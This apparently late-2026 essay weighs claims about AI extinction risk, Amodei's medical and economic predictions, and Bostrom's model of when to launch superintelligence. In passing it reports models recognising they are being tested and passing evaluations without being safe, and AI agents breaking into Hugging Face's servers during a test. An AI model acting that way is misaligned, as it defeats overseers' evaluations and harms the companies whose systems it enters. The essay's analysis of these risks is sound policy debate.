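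The companies have also slightly scaled back their promise of embedded evaluators. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. The companies have therefore taken some action, but much less than one would expect of people who thought they had a one in ten chance of killing everybody and were free to stop. Whether they are free to stop is disputed, since each expects its rivals to continue.

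### How much insiders know

Deferring to experts is reasonable when they have evidence that others lack. AI researchers have some because they work with unreleased models. Coxon told Axios that models that detect they are being tested have become "just a daily fact" of the job. But no one has worked with a superintelligence, so an insider's forecast of what one would do depends on the same arguments that anyone can read.

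Hubinger's less famous statement, that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, is better evidence than his claim that the chance of extinction is above 10 percent. He was in a good position to know whether Anthropic had a plan, and admitting that it didn't was against his employer's interest. He had no comparable way to observe the chance of extinction.

Two explanations would each produce the pattern Marks describes among senior staff. Those who see most of the evidence may find it frightening. Or, because the company's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to build a more safety-minded company, its early employees may have joined because they were already frightened.

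Counting the people who warn can also mislead. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, and the number later passed 1,300. The letter, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it leaves out extinction, which made it easier to sign. The signatures show wide concern about losing control of automated research, but a signer need not expect catastrophe.

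The size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his warning. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his post with a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg thinks the public had changed more than the argument, partly because voters had turned against data centres in early 2026. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible the more often people encounter it.

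Some experts disagree, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, who doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the fear is really about one narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools, no guardrails and days of unsupervised running time. He says OpenAI found no high-severity incidents in tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents. He proposes that companies stop building the narrow kind, and thinks they would lose almost nothing by doing so.

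Newport is right that the accidents of 2026 came from a set-up that companies could have avoided. The remedy looks more expensive than he suggests, because customers pay for coding agents that can work for a long time unsupervised, and the same persistence helps an agent break into systems. Newport is skeptical of the larger claims about AI, but he also says that harm on a huge scale does not require superintelligence, so he too is asking for action.

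### Who gains from fear, and who gains from calm

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang suggested that AI companies issue warnings to excite their market, asking "Who doesn't want their market to be hysterical about their product" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made a related charge in October 2025, when he accused an Anthropic co-founder of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to favour one's own company. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought the accusation was convenient for Anthropic's opponents and judged that the company's leaders "aren't faking it".

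Even so, the incentive is real. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei asked for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The sale raised $81 billion in November. A company with that much money can afford compulsory testing and a 90-day wait much more easily than a small rival can.

However, some people gave up a good deal to make their warnings. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, but the slowdown he wants would hardly raise their value. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

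An act is better evidence of sincerity when it requires a sacrifice. Suppose a company would warn the public with 90 percent probability if it believed in the danger, and with 60 percent probability if it only wanted publicity. An observer who thought these two motives equally likely should be only 60 percent confident that the company is sincere after hearing the warning. Now suppose that 1 in 100 frightened researchers would resign just before a large payout, but only 1 in 2,000 unfrightened researchers would. An observer who thought a researcher equally likely to be frightened or not should become about 95 percent confident that the researcher is frightened after seeing such a resignation. These figures are invented, but the resignation would remain the stronger evidence under most reasonable changes to them.

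People who deny the danger also have incentives to do so. Huang's company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Zuckerberg's position suits Meta's support for open models, and Trump does not want China to catch up. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss someone's view, Huang's would have to be dismissed along with Amodei's.

A claim can also be true when the person making it has something to gain. A salesman's commission is a good reason to inspect a roof instead of taking his word that it is sound, but it isn't evidence that the roof leaks. Discounting everyone with a stake wouldn't settle the dispute either, because people with little to gain also disagree. Newport doesn't expect today's methods to produce superintelligence. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, sees a substantial chance that AI will kill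 most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. In 1959, when nobody had an AI product to sell, I. J. Good raised the possibility of extermination.

A company's motives matter more for judging the laws it proposes than for judging the danger. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress surfaced in October. It would have let a judge halt a model only if the model was about to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, and it would have overridden some state rules. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law. A company can be sincere about a danger and still prefer laws that suit it, so legislators have reason to read its drafts with suspicion.

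### What a p(doom) measures

An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down from the base rate, which is how often similar houses have burned. Superintelligence has no base rate, because we have no record of other civilisations that built it. A p(doom) is therefore a personal judgement, like the odds at which someone would accept a bet. Some of these judgements are more careful than others, but none is a measurement, as The Next Web says of Hubinger's figure.

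| Whose estimate | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | No date given | 10–20% |
| Typical machine learning researcher, 2022 | AI advances cause extinction or something similarly severe | No date given | 5% |
| The same survey, asked about loss of control | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | No date given | 10% |
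| Huang, 2026 | The end of the world | By 2030 | 0% |

The 2022 survey, run by the research group AI Impacts and quoted by Nolan, shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the question about loss of control should have received a lower number than the broader question, but it received double. One likely reason is that people find a specific route to disaster easier to imagine than disaster in general. If a few words can double the typical answer, a five-point difference between two people's estimates may mean very little. The survey is also four years old, so it's a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

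Time spans cause just as much confusion. If Hubinger's 10 percent were spread evenly over ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 4 percent. It would be lower still if he thinks the danger begins only once superintelligence exists. He and Huang therefore disagree much less about 2030 than they appear to when "more than 10 percent" is set against "zero." Someone who really gave an event zero probability could never change their mind, whatever the evidence, so Huang presumably means that the chance is too small to matter.

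The estimates also vary by group. A safety researcher at Anthropic has chosen a career that makes sense only if the risk is considerable, whereas the survey covered machine learning researchers in general. The Next Web reports that many serious researchers give much lower figures than Hubinger, and that some put the risk at effectively zero.

Amodei's deeper objection is to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on what people do. Suppose someone thinks extinction has a 35 percent chance if companies race and a 5 percent chance if they take care, and that both courses are equally likely. That person's p(doom) is 20 percent, but the two conditional figures are far more useful because they show how much taking care would reduce the risk. Christiano's estimate of roughly 50 percent was similarly conditional on companies building AI as fast as they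 could.

Amodei claims that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China.

### The case against the numbers

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who spent much of their careers disputing apocalyptic claims about the environment, are sceptical of estimates of doom. They say that studying a catastrophe means examining each path that could lead to it and the assumptions behind any precise-looking figure. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the remedies are less sweeping than either side expects. They admit they have no special knowledge of AI.

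They also think extinction is the wrong standard. A nuclear war that left survivors, as RAND found it would, could still kill hundreds of millions of people. They find it odd that an AI could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet but could not make more warheads. One answer is that warheads need rare materials that governments guard closely, while greenhouse gases do not. Their broader point is still sound, because a government that prepared only for extinction would neglect terrible disasters that are more likely.

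Their argument that misalignment is an incoherent idea is weaker. They note that people apply the term both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website. But in both cases the model does something its developers did not intend, so one definition covers both. They are right that this definition does not settle whose intentions should count.

They add that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and that every prominent incident happened in testing. This is good evidence that the safeguards work on present models. It is less reassuring about later models, because a model that recognises tests can pass them without being safe, and because the incidents in testing harmed real companies.

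Defenders of p(doom) usually reply to critics that decisions need at least a rough probability. A government that spends nothing on a danger because nobody can measure it is acting as if the probability were close to zero. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, take a middle position. They recommend preparing now with policies that would do little harm if the risk turned out to be exaggerated, an approach that only requires judging that the risk is not negligible.

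### When a small probability justifies precaution

Suppose that $20 billion of safeguards would cut the chance of an AI-designed pandemic by a tenth, that the pandemic would kill 10 million people, and that the government could save 20,000 lives by spending the same money on hospitals. If the chance of the pandemic without the safeguards is 5 percent, the safeguards prevent 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 million = 50,000 expected deaths and are the better purchase. If the chance is 0.5 percent, they prevent 5,000 expected deaths, and the hospitals are better.

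The two choices are equal at 2 percent, so the government only needs to know whether the true figure is above 2 percent, not whether it is 4 or 9. For a disaster that would kill all 8.2 billion people, the threshold is about one in 41,000 by the same calculation. So somebody who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still support expensive precautions.

But the calculation assumes that the precaution reduces the risk. If a careful company stops work, that might lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, while less careful rivals take the lead and raise it by two. Stopping would then increase the risk overall, and multiplying by 8.2 billion would only make the loss larger. This problem is worst at very small probabilities, because nobody can tell whether a measure raises or lowers a one-in-a-billion risk.

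One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Anthropic by arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if Amodei thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well when his company moves quickly and only 60 percent when somebody else does. The argument is valid, but it depends on a company's opinion of itself. If the leaders of three companies each believe that theirs is the safest, at least two are wrong, and all three keep racing.

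A slowdown that bound every company would avoid the problem, but it faces legal and political obstacles. A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September alleges that leading AI companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, because subscribers would get less for their money. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help. Even a law that bound every American company would leave China free to continue. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause first and use the time to negotiate.

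## The promise of cured disease and abundance

A slowdown would also delay any benefits from AI, so the harm it would do depends on how large those benefits are and how soon they would come. Amodei, who now wants the industry to slow down, has made the most careful case that they are huge and would come soon. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

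Like Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, this prediction is conditional. The five to ten years start only once someone has built what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, can direct laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. The best models of December 2026 fit part of this description, since they have proved famous theorems, but they are still much worse at choosing research goals. Amodei has therefore not missed a deadline, and current results can show only whether AI has begun to change medicine and the economy as he expects.

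### What Amodei predicts

Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95 percent or more, and that the human lifespan could double to 150 years. On an aggressive timeline, all this would happen between 2031 and 2036. He admits that he used no rigorous method to make these predictions and that they will almost certainly be wrong in their details.

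He starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of talent limits the pace of discovery, millions of AI biologists might make such discoveries ten times as fast.

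The CRISPR example is persuasive for ideas that only require connecting known facts. But it is a success viewed in hindsight, and we don't know how many equally clever ideas failed in the laboratory.

Some of the trends Amodei cites also support his predictions less than they seem to. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87 percent in a hundred years, and a 95 percent cut would take nearly 150. He also calls a doubled lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, though he acknowledges that most of that rise came from saving children. If 40 percent of people die as babies and everyone else dies at 67, life expectancy is about 40. Saving all the babies would raise it to 67 without any adult living longer, so the trend is weak evidence that anyone can slow ageing.

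Amodei is less confident about poverty, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to solve with intelligence than scientific problems are. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. In his "dream scenario," developing economies grow by 20 percent a year. At that rate, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, if the population stayed the same.

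He also lists what would hold back even a superhuman scientist. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. The necessary data may not exist, and some systems are too chaotic for anybody to predict. Laws and habits change slowly, and physics sets absolute limits. For these reasons he rejects the idea that AI would transform the world within days, and is very sceptical that it could deliver a century of progress in biology in one year.

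Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) promises more and says much less about such obstacles. Its predictions include dramatically faster productivity growth throughout the economy. Sam Altman's version is vaguer. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi quotes Altman's June 2025 announcement that "the takeoff has started" and complains that he is trying to persuade people everything will be fine. According to TechRadar, Altman also wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that the gradual changes will look big in a few decades, a prediction that almost any future would fit. By July 2026, Fortune (2026) reports, he was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence. Amodei's essay is the best to test because it names diseases, percentages and dates.

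### A better diagnosis on a test

Doctors can diagnose a disease correctly and still have no treatment for it, so an AI's good score on a diagnostic test is weaker evidence for Amodei's prediction than an improvement in patients' health. Most improvements in health still fall well short of a cure.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that it solved 83.2 percent of 304 complex published cases, while generalist doctors with reference materials solved 36.1 percent. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3 percent and the doctors 46.8 percent. The system started with only the patient's complaint and had to ask for everything else, as a doctor would, but the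 patients were simulated from written records.

That gap is very large, but the comparison favours the AI. Specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the published ones, and UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the study compared the system with neither. The emergency records all had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, which real emergencies often lack. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that the software supplying the information could invent an answer when the record did not contain one. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the cases corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so the diagnoses used for scoring were not fully reliable either.

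The system's lead over doctors also depends on the conditions the doctors work under. When Microsoft announced an early version in June 2025, King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it scored up to 85 percent, more than four times the score of experienced physicians. In the 2026 study, where doctors could look things up, the system scored 2.3 times as high as they did.

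Most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. According to UA.News, GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9 percent of the complex cases, and Microsoft's system added only about four points. The system also cut the estimated cost of testing. The result matters more for patients because many people already have access to models at least as good as GPT-5. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care.

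### Better outcomes for patients

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening used real patients and comes closer to measuring their health. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them spot cancers.

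Mammography screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, with the same rate of false alarms. It also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a fall of 12 percent. The plausible range runs from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so chance could easily explain the difference. The result met the researchers' goal of showing that AI was no more than 20 percent worse.

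These rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. For every seven extra cancers found with AI, only about one fewer turned up before the next screening. Some of the others were probably cancers that the next screening would have caught, and finding those early may save lives. Others may never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. That is less of a worry because the AI improved detection of invasive cancers but not of the earliest, contained kind. Researchers will need many more years to learn whether fewer women die.

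The trial began in 2021 and its results came out in January 2026, when the AI it tested was already old. The same will be true of most careful medical trials while AI improves this quickly, so they may understate what the latest systems can do for patients.

### Drugs that AI helped to design

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin. Its owner, Takeda, expects the FDA to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

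Zasocitinib helps people with psoriasis. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two large trials, 61 and 52 percent of patients had improved by at least 90 percent after 16 weeks, compared with 5 and 4 percent on a placebo and about 16 percent on an older pill. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in another trial it completely cleared the skin of more than 35 percent of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for a rival drug. But it is a daily treatment, and a competing pill already approved by the FDA did nearly as well in its own trials. AI's share of the credit is also disputed, because the company that discovered zasocitinib combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

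Rentosertib has a better claim to be an AI drug, because Insilico Medicine used AI to design the molecule and to choose its target, a protein that nobody had linked to fibrosis before. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills about 40,000 Americans a year. DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* describes a trial of 71 patients in which those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20.3.

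Only some of the 71 patients took the highest dose, and for just 12 weeks. A larger trial will therefore give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for a year, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The first patient took a dose in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator said approval would take three to four years "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026), so patients may have to wait until 2029 or 2030.

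Other candidates have failed, including Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Bilodeau also reports that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but that the advantage might not last.

A higher success rate in phase 1 alone would have a limited effect. Most drugs that fail in trials fail later, when researchers find out whether they work in sick people. By the FDA's general figures, about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of the remainder pass phase 3. Only about 6 percent pass all three. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 90 percent and changed nothing else, about 8 percent would pass all three. AI may be very good at designing a molecule that blocks a protein without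 being able to predict whether blocking it helps patients.

### Why a proof can take days and a drug takes years

OpenAI's agents could solve the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours because software can check a proof almost instantly, but no software can yet check whether a drug will help a patient a year from now. A trial that measures patients after 52 weeks takes at least that long, however many agents work on it. Doctors also have to find willing patients, and they start with small groups so that an unexpected side effect harms few people.

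Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and another seven to test and approve. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from eleven years to eight.

| What AI changes | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| Faster discovery | 1 year | 7 years | 8 years |
| Instant discovery | None | 7 years | 7 years |
| Faster discovery, trials half as long | 1 year | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |

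Rentosertib roughly matches the row for faster discovery. Insilico had it ready for human testing in under two years, instead of the usual four or five, but its human trials are taking as long as those of other drugs. On these figures, a drug discovered today would reach patients at the end of 2033, well into the period when Amodei hoped most diseases would be beaten.

AI could still do a lot of good without speeding up the development of any single drug, by supplying many more candidates at once. If each candidate has a 6 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46 percent with ten candidates and 95 percent with fifty. This assumes that the candidates succeed or fail independently, but fifty drugs based on the same mistaken theory of Alzheimer's would probably all fail.

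### Whether AI could speed up the trials

Amodei expected the objection that clinical trials are slow, and his reply is strong. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need huge trials to tell such a small benefit from chance.

Amodei is right that if AI finds drugs that work extremely well, proving that they work will be much quicker, because the trials will need fewer people. If half of patients recover without a drug and 55 percent recover with it, a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If 90 percent recover with the drug, about 20 in each group are enough. Amodei points out that regulators cleared the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. He also hopes that AI will build better laboratory models of disease, so that fewer drugs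 fail in people, and help improve the trial system or find places with less bureaucracy.

Safety testing is harder to speed up. Researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Zasocitinib beat a placebo by a very large margin, but Takeda's application still relies on data from nearly 3,000 patients. Harms that take five years to appear can't be observed in a shorter trial. The vaccines were quick partly because governments paid for the stages of development to overlap, and because the epidemic was spreading so fast that researchers could soon see who was protected. Political will mattered as much as scientific talent, and AI may not be able to supply political will.

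The promise of longer life is the hardest to test, because a trial of an anti-ageing drug could last decades. Amodei thinks the most important thing researchers lack may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would show within months whether a treatment was working. Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six such measures. But a drug can improve a marker without making anyone live longer, so researchers have to check the marker against real lifespans before they can trust it.

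Several results would show that the optimists are right about trials, but none has happened yet. The earliest would probably be a phase 2 success rate for AI-designed drugs well above the usual one in three. It would be more impressive if researchers published an AI's predictions for a long list of trials before the results came in, and most proved correct. Regulators might then accept simulations in place of some stages, and drugs approved this way would have to be at least as safe as those approved the old way. Eventually, death rates from cancer would have to fall much faster than 2 percent a year.

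### Abundance in the economic figures

For AI to end poverty, people will have to produce far more per hour of work. Spending on AI is a poor measure of this, because a data centre adds to a country's gross domestic product (GDP) while it is being built, even if it turns out to be useless.

Companies in the United States now spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how this spending has affected GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Most of the money buys imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. Including the effect of the stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6 percent. Furman warns that these estimates come from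 only one model.

The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports that estimates of AI investment's share of American economic growth in 2025 range from almost none to 92 percent, depending largely on how economists treat imports.

Furman's model leaves out any effect of AI on productivity, and he considers the signs of one so far "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, agree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. But they finished most of the work in June, before the autumn's advances, and they consider large and lasting gains likely.

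These figures are only weak evidence against Amodei's prediction, because the period it covers has barely begun and new technology takes time to spread. They are stronger evidence against the view that the economic takeoff has already begun. The dramatic acceleration Andreessen predicted has not appeared after three years either, although official statistics may miss some of the value of free services. The figures also cover one of the richest countries in the world, and give no reason to expect 20 percent growth in the poorest.

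### The same obstacles to disaster

The bottlenecks that delay cures would also delay some catastrophes, since many weapons require experiments and factories too. Critics who think biology is too slow for AI to cure most diseases by 2036 have the same reason to doubt that it will quickly develop a plague. Optimists who expect AI to find ways around slow experiments should also expect it to help attackers do so.

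However, an attacker can skip most of the steps that make medicine slow. A weapon needs no regulatory approval, and a contagious virus spreads by itself. Some attacks don't involve biology at all, and OpenAI's agents needed only days to gain deep access to Hugging Face's servers.

Optimists also have the advantage that their predictions can come partly true, whereas extinction is all or nothing. A drug that helps only half of the people who take it can still be a major success, and medicine can improve one disease at a time. AI could do an enormous amount of good even if completing Amodei's list takes decades longer than he predicts.

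People also cannot opt out of living in a world with superintelligence the way a patient can refuse to join a drug trial. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls Amodei's essay inspired and shares much of his excitement about what aligned AI could do for health, but objects that Amodei may launch such a system without asking everyone else. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

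## Bostrom's argument that delay also costs lives

If superintelligence could greatly lengthen human life, people who die before it arrives would miss that benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore argues that delay can lose more life than it saves. He still takes the risk of extinction by AI as seriously as he did in his 2014 book, but he argues that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban because they believe building superintelligence would kill everyone. Bostrom replies that everyone will eventually die without it too.

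He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table but will die before long without the operation. Whether and when to operate depends on the odds, whether a better surgeon might become available, and how good life would be afterwards.

The paper adopts the person-affecting view, so it counts only people who are already alive. It leaves out the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future.

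### The rule for launching

Suppose the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, L₀ the number of years people can expect to live without superintelligence, and L₁ the number they can expect if the launch succeeds. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, which is the same as x < 1 − L₀ / L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L₁, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. With a constant yearly risk, the average remaining lifespan is one divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years. On these figures, launching raises life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below 97 percent. If success raised life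 expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the risk would have to be below 33 percent. If life afterwards were also twice as good, each year would count double and the limit would rise to 67 percent.

The limit is as high as 97 percent because the possible gain is so large. Someone who cares only about the average outcome should accept very bad odds for 35 times as many years. But Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, and his later models account for this reluctance.

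### How long to wait

Waiting could make a launch safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in each year before the launch, and safety research removes a fixed share of the launch's remaining risk each year.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The first year of waiting cuts it by five percentage points. Each person also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying that year, before a launch that would have had even odds of saving them, so waiting lowers their chance of being saved by only about 1.25 points and is clearly worthwhile. The yearly gain shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals the loss when the risk reaches about 19 percent, after 9.4 years.

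The waiting times below come from Bostrom's paper, and the last column applies his formula.

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Launch once the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
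| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Bostrom's argument favours an early launch if safety research progresses very slowly, because waiting gains little, and also if it progresses very quickly, because a short wait is enough.

However, the model overstates the cost of a short wait. At the model's death rate of 2.5 percent a year, 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die annually. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76 percent. A constant risk gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years, when most people now alive are still fairly young. With the real death rate in Bostrom's formula, someone facing a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait roughly ten years, not eight months.

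Bostrom's later models change other assumptions, such as how much future years count. Many people care less about benefits that are further off, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. An expected 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years and an expected 40 about 18, so the limit in the choice between now and never falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

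The assumptions matter most when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its current level each year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. With discounting, the best wait is 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. If each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, the wait becomes 4.4 years. Bostrom concludes that the best delays tend to be modest, but that conclusion depends heavily on how fast safety improves and how people value distant years.

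### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then pause briefly before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk that launching the system kills everyone falls by nearly half in the first 16 months and much more slowly after that. The best pause is about 16 months whether that risk starts at 20 percent or at 50 percent. If it starts at 50 percent, it is still about 26 percent at launch.

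This advice depends on people being able to safely study a finished system before they launch it. In the model, the AI cannot cause a catastrophe until launch. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a much more capable system could do its worst damage during the pause that is supposed to make it safe. Bostrom accepts that deployment may be gradual, with no single launch, and expects his reasoning to still apply. But the case for developing AI quickly is weaker if the danger begins during development.

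He also models a developer who tests the system and launches only when the results are good enough. He assumes weak tests: a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each one 80 percent of the time, so it would pass three in a row about half the time. Real tests could be even less informative if models recognise that they are being tested.

It is also unclear who would pause. Bostrom thinks the least harmful pause would be one in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates such leads at a few months, much shorter than the 16 months that would be best in his scenario. A longer pause would probably need a government order or a treaty. He warns that these could push research into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. Chips and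 algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, making progress dangerously sudden once the pause ended.

### A rescue for one person and a danger to another

Bostrom uses a single average for the whole world, although he acknowledges that the best launch date differs from person to person. The next table shows how much it differs, based on calculations that apply his rule but are not his own.

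| Years someone can expect without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 5 years | If success adds 20 years | If success gives everyone 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 67% | 99% |
| 40 | 11% | 33% | 97% |
| 70 | 7% | 22% | 95% |

Suppose a launch has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise add 20 years to each life. Someone with 10 years left could then expect 0.7 × 30 = 21 years, more than twice as many as before, but someone with 70 years left could expect 0.7 × 90 = 63, a loss of seven. Their average rises from 40 years to 42, so someone deciding by the average would approve the launch even though it lowers the second person's life expectancy.

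The disagreement nearly disappears in the last column because 1,400 years is so much longer than any normal life. Bostrom's largest figures therefore make old and young people seem to agree more than they would if superintelligence brought only ordinary medical progress.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

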